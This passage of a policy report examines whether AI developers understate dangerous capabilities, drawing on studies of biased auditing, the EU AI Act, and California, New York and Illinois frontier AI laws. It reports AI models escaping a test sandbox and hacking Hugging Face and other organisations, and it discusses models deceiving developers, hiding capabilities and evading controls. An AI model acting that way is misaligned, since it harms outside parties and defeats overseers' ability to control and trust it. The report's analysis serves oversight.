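Duflo and colleagues then changed the auditors' incentives in an experiment with 473 factories. They randomly assigned about half the factories to a new system, in which they chose each auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

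False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparing each firm's reports under the two gave much the same result, so the drop was not due to the new system attracting more honest people. Factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still put 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

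The outside auditors in the old system already had professional qualifications, could serve one client only for a limited time and could lose their licence. An AI company that chooses and pays its own reviewer has a similar arrangement, though its reviewer may be far more scrupulous. The experiment assigned auditors at random, changed their pay and added repeat measurements all at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed to the improvement. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. Higher pay achieves little if nobody checks the work, and an auditor whom the factory can replace still has a reason to be lenient.

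Tax offers a cleaner comparison between income that only the taxpayer reports and income that a third party also reports. Danish employers and banks report wages and interest to the tax authority, while people with other income, such as the self-employed, largely declare it themselves. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The audits found almost no evasion on income reported by third parties, but substantial evasion on self-reported income. The next year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties had already reported.

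This is strong evidence that the chance of discovery matters, because people in the same tax system were almost perfectly honest about income that third parties reported, but not about income they reported themselves. It also suggests that evasion isn't simply a matter of character. Denmark's overall evasion rate was modest because third parties reported most income. There is slight evidence of the same effect among German banks. Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk less for the few borrowers with a published credit rating, which supervisors could compare with the bank's own estimate.

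### Firms that report against themselves

Some firms report violations that the authorities might never have found. The US Environmental Protection Agency encourages this by waiving or reducing penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that volunteered violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators had shifted enforcement away from these firms, and the improvement suggests that this was justified.

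This is evidence against a blanket distrust of self-reporting, but it covers only the firms that came forward. In an earlier version of the study, circulated in 2008, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of improvement among facilities with clean records and none among those with more problematic histories. Companies also seem to have used the policy more to disclose reporting violations than serious emissions. If AI developers are similar, a company that voluntarily declares it has crossed a threshold has earned some trust, but we can infer little from its declaration about whether a competitor that declares nothing is being honest.

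Banks also sometimes overstated their risk. From 2002 to 2006, the banks in the trading study breached their own risk figures only 0.09 times a quarter, about a seventh of the expected rate. Begley and colleagues suggest that fear of the yellow zone may help explain this. During the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, breaches rose to 1.52 a quarter. Some of that rise came from volatile markets, but the link between low capital and breaches was also much stronger just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. A firm's good record in easy times may therefore be a poor guide to how it will report when accurate reporting would hurt it. Likewise, an AI developer's findings from the years when its models were far from any threshold may be weak evidence of its candour.

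### How far the comparison with AI holds

These studies make it likely that the motive to understate affects some AI determinations. Groups as different as bankers, factory auditors and Danish taxpayers all reported less accurately when they gained from it and nobody could easily check. AI developers have at least as much discretion as the banks did, since they often choose the threshold as well as the method.

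We cannot infer from these studies how large the effect is in AI or which companies it affects. Researchers tend to look for misreporting where they already suspect it. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo and colleagues before the experiment began that the audits were unreliable. Neither the 29% rate of false compliance there nor the banks' 20% can be used as an estimate for AI.

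Another difference is that a bank saves a little capital whenever it understates a risk, however large the risk is, while an AI developer gains only if understating a capability keeps its model below a threshold. The banks' steady bias may therefore exaggerate the problem for models far from a threshold and underestimate it for models close to one. Gujarat's pollution limit is a better match because it is also a threshold.

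The most important difference is that the truth about a bank or a factory eventually comes out. A borrower defaults within the year or doesn't, a trading loss shows up the same day, and the engineers in Gujarat typically returned about ten days after the auditor. If an AI company reports an acceleration factor of 1.8 when the correct figure was 2.2, no later event will reveal the mistake. A particular model's abilities can be rechecked reasonably well, because the company can keep a copy and an outside team can repeat the tests with better elicitation. But nobody can rerun a company's research from last spring. A reviewer can only go back over the records, which may be as ambiguous as the ones METR saw at Anthropic.

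There is also no obvious equivalent of the Danish employer. A cloud provider may know roughly how much computation a developer used, so a second source is possible for compute thresholds. But the people who can see how much AI has sped up a company's research are mostly its own employees.

Differing definitions also make AI developers' self-assessments hard to compare. A limit of 150 milligrams means the same thing at every factory, and "default" means nearly the same thing at every German bank, but AI developers have different thresholds for research automation and have revised them repeatedly. Reports of "not crossed" from two companies, or from one company a year apart, may therefore refer to different thresholds.

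There are too few reports for most of the statistical tests. If all twelve companies that METR counted with frontier frameworks published a determination every quarter, they would need more than ten years to match the 497 observations in the trading study. Testing for clustering just under a threshold needs less data in principle. If honest AI companies landed there 19% of the time, as the engineers' particle readings did, and biased ones 73% of the time, as the auditors' did, three such results in a row would be about 57 times as likely from a biased company as from an honest one, assuming the reports were independent.

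But the 19% came from measuring the factories again, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for AI. The reports also aren't independent of each other, since steadily improving models approach a threshold gradually. Many determinations don't give a number that could cluster just below the threshold, only a conclusion that the model falls short. A run of narrow misses is therefore a reason to examine a developer's evidence, but it is far from proof of understatement.

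Direct checking is more practical for AI because there are so few leading developers. Gujarat's pollution board is responsible for about 20,000 factories and cannot watch them all. A regulator that wanted to repeat the most important tests at every leading AI company would need skilled staff and legal access, but would have only about a dozen companies to visit.

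## The EU AI Act: a compute presumption, a notification and a rebuttal

The EU AI Act relies less on self-assessment than most AI rules to decide which models need close supervision. Its heaviest duties fall on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are broadly capable models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act identifies most of them by their training compute, so a developer can do little to avoid this classification by understating what a model can do. Once a model is classified, though, the developer makes most of the judgements about its capabilities.

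### From presumption to designation

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve. The Commission's *Article 51* page reproduces the article as it stood on 27 July 2026.

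Because that definition is hard to apply, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets it. This works much like a rule-out standard, since a model above the threshold is in the class unless its provider (the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the EU market) can show otherwise.

A model below the compute threshold can also have high-impact capabilities, in which case its provider must still notify the Commission. But the provider would identify those capabilities only by interpreting its own test results. The Act therefore contains a self-assessed capability threshold for models that match the most advanced ones with less compute.

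According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that the model will meet it. The second trigger exists because companies plan large training runs and reserve computing power well in advance, according to the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. A provider may therefore have to notify the Commission before it has a finished model to test.

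With its notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), providers support this argument with evidence about the model's capabilities. The Commission must reject the argument if it is not "sufficiently substantiated". Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider must also carry out its duties while it waits for an answer, so it can't delay them by submitting a weak argument.

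The rebuttal gives a provider a motive to understate its model's capabilities, because low scores could free it from the regime, and the provider runs most of the tests itself. But the Commission makes the decision and the provider bears the burden of proof, so a rebuttal based on thin testing should fail. A company that advertises the world's best model would also struggle to tell a regulator that the same model is unremarkable. The procedure is probably most attractive to companies somewhat behind the frontier that have used a lot of computation to train a mediocre model.

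The Commission can also designate a model that no provider has notified. It may do this on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who can raise the alarm when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should weigh:

- the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the training compute
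- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users, and its number of registered end users.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons". If the Commission refuses, the provider has to wait at least another six months.

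AI research automation does not trigger designation, because neither Article 51 nor Annex XIII mentions it. A company whose models doubled its pace of research would not have to notify the Commission for that reason. The nearest criterion is autonomy, one of several factors listed in Annex XIII, and a model that could carry out long research projects alone would probably rate highly on it. But the criteria describe models, so they don't cover an acceleration factor, which describes a company. They are unlikely to change soon, because the Commission gave work on them low priority for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

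### Counting the computation

A compute threshold leaves a provider some room for interpretation, though less than a capability threshold does. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, takes 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10% below the Act's 10²⁵ threshold.

That sum covers only the main training run. According to the Act's preamble, the total that counts under the Act includes every activity meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (European Commission, *Recital 111*). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidelines count the same items.

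Synthetic data is training text that another model has written. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on one, because the model runs without adjusting its parameters. If a second model of the same size wrote 6 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, generating them added 2 × 10¹¹ × (6 × 10¹²), or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the finished model on 2 trillion further tokens would add the same amount, and either addition alone would put the model over the compute threshold.

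| What the provider counts | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run, 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing 6 trillion synthetic tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.02 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning on 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.14 × 10²⁵ |

The preamble's wording excludes computation used only for testing, since testing does not enhance the model, but the boundary between testing and training is not always clear. If a model attempts thousands of programming problems, the provider is testing it when it only records the scores, but training it when it uses the successful attempts to improve the model. A provider close to the compute threshold would have a reason to describe such work as testing.

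The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers choose how to estimate the total, as long as they believe the figure is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ operations when the true total was anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. It could base the estimate on either its hardware or the model's size. Over 52 days, 5,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% of their maximum speed and just over 10²⁵ at 45%.

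These choices matter only when a model's training compute is within a few tens of per cent of the threshold. They could determine whether a mid-sized company's model exceeds it, but no defensible assumption about chip speed would bring a model trained with ten times the threshold compute below it.

The Commission can change the compute threshold through secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local firms. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, noted that by April 2026 tens of models were about to pass 10²⁵ FLOP and the Commission had still not committed to an update. The threshold had not changed by late July. Raising it would spare providers of weaker models the paperwork, but identifying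 any model between the old and new thresholds would then depend on its provider noticing that it had high-impact capabilities, or on the Commission designating it.

### Models that stay inside the company

The Act regulates models on the EU market and excludes those that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. It therefore covers unreleased models poorly, and these may be the ones that speed up AI research most.

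The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) narrows the gap somewhat. A model also counts as on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system that the provider sells or puts into service. Models used for purely internal processes can be exempt, but systemic-risk models cannot. It is unclear whether these rules cover an American company that uses an unreleased model in America to help build the next one.

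Lawyers were arguing about a similar question in 2026, after models from several companies broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) found legal experts doubtful about how far the EU's powers extend, and *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from testing. If the Act covers only released models, the Commission might first hear about a model's research abilities months after the company began to rely on them. A company could then delay a determination by delaying the release.

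### The code of practice

Providers of systemic-risk models have to evaluate the models, test them against deliberate attacks, protect them from theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarises. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

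Developers regain discretion here because each signatory defines its own risk tiers, mostly in terms of model capabilities, and can largely reuse the thresholds in its existing framework. It must explain why the risk at a given tier is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. If it concludes that the risk is not acceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead, which may mean restricting the model or keeping it off the market. The consequences of crossing a tier therefore depend largely on what the provider wrote in its own framework.

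Every signatory to the code must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists models that autonomously create or improve AI systems as one possible source of this risk. It also includes a separate instruction to consider whether a model can automate AI research.

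The European rules count research automation only as a possible source of other risks, and the code does not fix the level at which it becomes serious. One provider could set its tier at the work of a junior researcher and another at the work of an entire research staff. A provider might also find that its models have doubled the pace of research under close human direction, and reasonably conclude that nobody has lost control. That conclusion could be correct without addressing the concern about speed.

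#### Model reports

Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains how the provider tested the model, why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. In limited cases, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later. It must update the report when the reasoning no longer holds and, in most cases, at least every six months for its most capable models.

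The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A public authority therefore sees more than the readers of a typical company risk report, which makes a false statement riskier. This access helps less against weak elicitation, because the AI Office sees only the tests that the provider ran and their scores. To address this, the code requires evaluations that minimise under-elicitation, including the possibility that a model hides its capabilities. An official would still need considerable expertise to judge from a report whether the testers had tried hard enough.

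#### Outside evaluators and internal checks

The code also requires evaluations by qualified, independent outsiders, with two exceptions. A provider may skip them if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It may also skip them if it searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

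The exception for similarly safe models has the same flaw as Anthropic's rule on outside review, since a provider that misjudges the comparison also avoids outside evaluation. The code reduces this risk by setting conditions for the comparison and letting the AI Office see the reasoning. The other exception could easily apply to research automation, since few people outside the leading companies know how to measure it, and many of them have worked for one. When outsiders take part, the provider usually chooses and pays them, as factories in Gujarat did with their auditors.

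Under the code, signatories must divide responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Separating the people who own a risk from those who check the work should catch some biased judgements. But they all work for the same company, and in the valuation experiment even advisers on a fixed fee favoured their own side.

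### What classification costs

Being in the systemic-risk class probably adds little work for the largest developers, because they already had frameworks and testing teams before the Act applied. A smaller company with a single model above 10²⁵ FLOP may have to build these from scratch, so smaller companies are likely to have a stronger motive to escape the class. Within the class, the motive to understate capabilities is stronger for companies whose models are close to a tier that would delay a release.

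The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission can also fine companies for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests, and for refusing access to a model. The European rules are therefore unusual in penalizing the understatement itself.

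Whether the fine is large enough to deter understatement depends on the chance of discovery. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion would lose €200 million if it admitted that a model had reached a tier and delayed the release. The largest possible fine is €600 million. Under the decision rule set out earlier, the fine alone makes admission the better choice only if the chance of discovery is above one in three. That threshold would be lower if the company also risked losing trust or having to withdraw the model, and higher if the fine were below the maximum. The Commission also has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, so a sincere but biased assessment could escape punishment unless the bias amounted to negligence.

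### How the AI Office can check

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed obligations for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 but did not delay the enforcement date for general-purpose models. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

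The Commission can now demand documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. Article 93 lets it order a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Before issuing such an order, it may hold talks with the provider and make binding any commitments the provider offers. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also evaluate models before their release.

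These powers allow the kind of second measurement that exposed the false audits in Gujarat, at least of a model's capabilities. An acceleration factor would still be much harder to check. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. That is a small team, even with only about a dozen leading developers to examine. In October, Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement was growing.

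The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their specific duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the security questions covered protection against theft, monitoring after release and how much access outside evaluators get. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which may uncover more selective reporting than the formal requests, since employees know which results a company left out.

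Accounts differ on which leading companies received formal requests. Cornelißen wrote in September that the requests went mainly to firms without existing informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received one. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office wrote to both companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The dispute concerned security incidents, and none of these accounts suggests that the AI Office has challenged a company's judgement about research automation.

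No notification, rebuttal, designation or fine appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade-secret protection, but no list appears to be available. The AI Office evidently has a working view of which companies belong on it, since it sent some of them the additional questions. OpenAI has also filed an incident report with the Commission, which the Act requires of providers of systemic-risk models.

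Companies send their full model reports to the AI Office, not to the public, so only the Office's officials can compare what a company tells them about research automation with what it tells investors.

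## California, New York and Illinois: laws that enforce a developer's own thresholds

California, New York and Illinois let each AI developer decide at what level a capability becomes dangerous. Their laws cover companies based on training compute and revenue. Each covered company writes its own capability thresholds into a public framework, and the state can fine it for not following that framework.

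### Which companies the laws cover

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law in full. The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's compute threshold. A model with 500 billion parameters would exceed California's threshold after about 33 trillion tokens of training. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The law doesn't mention computation used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts.

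The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company with a frontier model has to publish basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about its risks, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. Companies have little room to understate their revenue or compute, since accountants check revenue and a company can calculate its compute.

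New York's RAISE Act also originally used compute to identify large developers, but an amendment replaced that test with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The Illinois law, SB 315, closely follows the definitions and duties in the California and New York laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using "the same core regulatory template", so California's text is a reasonable guide to the other two.

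### What developers must publish

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee shows that legislators amended the bill to add capability thresholds, but the final text doesn't set any. The company must review its framework every year. It can make material changes without anyone's approval, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

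A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

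Faster AI research is not on this list, so a model that doubled its developer's pace of research would matter under SB 53 only if it made one of those incidents more likely. A developer could leave research automation out of its framework and probably still comply. A developer that included it might argue that the state couldn't enforce that part, because the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

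When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. Illinois doesn't require equivalent reports until January 2028, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

### What they must report about internal use

SB 53 addresses unreleased models more directly than the EU AI Act does. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

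These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. This gives a company less reason to hide that a model has crossed a threshold, since rivals won't learn of it from the state. But, as in the EU, outsiders cannot compare the summaries with what the company tells investors. Officials who read the summaries see the company's conclusions, but SB 53 gives them no right to test the models themselves.

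Illinois also requires frameworks to cover internal use, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). In New York, a report of a serious incident must state whether it involved internal use, according to IRMI, a risk management and insurance publisher.

### False statements and the good-faith exception

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they have followed their own frameworks. These bans do not apply to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances".

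A company that knew its model had crossed a threshold and publicly denied it would fall outside this exception. Unconscious bias is a harder case because an assessor who sincerely believes a biased estimate is acting in good faith. The state would have to show that the estimate was unreasonable, which would be difficult with evidence as ambiguous as METR found at Anthropic. The company can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Those records could help an investigator establish what the company knew at the time.

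### Incident deadlines

In California, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's limit is 72 hours. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the governor's memo on the agreed amendments described the 72 hours as starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. On that wording, a developer that was slow to make this determination would not be late in reporting, and the same is true of Anthropic's own 30-day deadline.

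Crossing a capability threshold is not an incident under California's law, so these deadlines don't apply when a developer determines that a model has crossed one. Most categories in the law's definition of an incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

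In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because nobody was hurt and the law excludes tests of this kind. The exclusion may not cover this test, since OpenAI designed it to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. Even then, the state would have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk.

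OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models for cybersecurity incidents during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

The three laws differ most in their deadlines, penalties and outside checks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
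|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | A new state office and the Attorney General | Attorney General |
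| Whistleblower provisions | Protection for staff who handle these risks, and an anonymous internal channel | None in the Act | Internal reporting duties stronger than California's |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

New York's governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and the final amendment in March 2026, as Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make further rules, so New York could tighten its requirements without passing another law. That office shares enforcement with the Attorney General, according to the law firm Davis Polk. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version has lower fines than the original proposal and drops its audits and whistleblower protections.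 This section takes the Illinois penalties from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and the incident deadlines from a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

### Why a vague threshold is safer

California can fine a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Such a failure is easier to prove when the developer's thresholds are more precise.

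Two cases in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* show the difference. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Comparing the score with the published limit was enough to see the problem. A later xAI model scored 49%, which is the kind of result we would expect if the incentive argument is right, though a single score just under a limit is weak evidence.

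In its framework, Google instead promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". After a February 2026 update, Google's Deep Think system scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson initially told the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety commitments, that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had run further safety evaluations. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the increase in performance was material, though critics can argue that it plainly was.

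The law also gives a developer a reason to conclude that its models haven't crossed its thresholds. Under a voluntary policy, a company could admit that a model had crossed one, skip the promised safeguards and face only criticism. Under SB 53, the same admission would give the Attorney General most of what is needed to prove a violation. If the company instead concludes that the model falls short of the threshold, its policy doesn't require the safeguards, and the state first has to show that the conclusion was wrong. The ban on false statements discourages understatement, but a missing safeguard is usually easier to prove than an unreasonable judgement.

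The fines alone are too small to remove the incentive to understate. Suppose admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would delay its release and cost the company $50 million. If silence risked only a single $1 million fine, silence would be cheaper even if discovery were certain. For a company that only just qualifies as large, the maximum fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with 3% under the EU AI Act. California's penalty applies to each violation, so the fines could add up, and a lawsuit might also force the company to hand over embarrassing internal documents.

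A company can reduce its legal exposure further by writing a separate document for the state. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* that defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed *Responsible Scaling Policy* remained voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is also separate from the company's main safety policy, and its definition of "loss of control" closely resembles SB 53's.

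Developers also have honest reasons to be vague. A precise but poorly chosen threshold might trigger safeguards for harmless models or miss dangerous ones. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. A vague threshold is therefore weak evidence that a company wants to avoid its obligations.

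### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the state's best source of information about an understatement. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, which includes failing to follow its published framework, or that it poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger.

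Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If a protected employee shows that their disclosure contributed to the company punishing them, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway.

An engineer who measures how much AI speeds up research may not count as one of these protected employees, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Vague thresholds also weaken the protection in practice, because an employee may struggle to decide whether a generous reading of "material" breaks the law, while a skipped test that the company had promised is easy to recognise.

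### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A High rating means roughly that a model could remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks.

The framework's safeguards for models with this rating include protection against misalignment, to a High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means a model acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

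The entry for that safeguard contains no further condition. But the neighbouring column describes the risk of models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for a severe threat such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has a High rating in any main category. This could apply to every High model, or only to those that also have long-range autonomy.

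#### The allegation and the reply

The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group also argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

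OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, acknowledges that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards apply to every model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy. It told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law. It said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

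Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. The column on risks somewhat supports OpenAI's reading, but the company explained that reading only when it released the model.

#### What the evidence on autonomy showed

OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. For autonomy, it relied on not yet having evidence that the model had the ability, while conceding in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, the weakness of its tests would have been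 a reason to require the safeguards.

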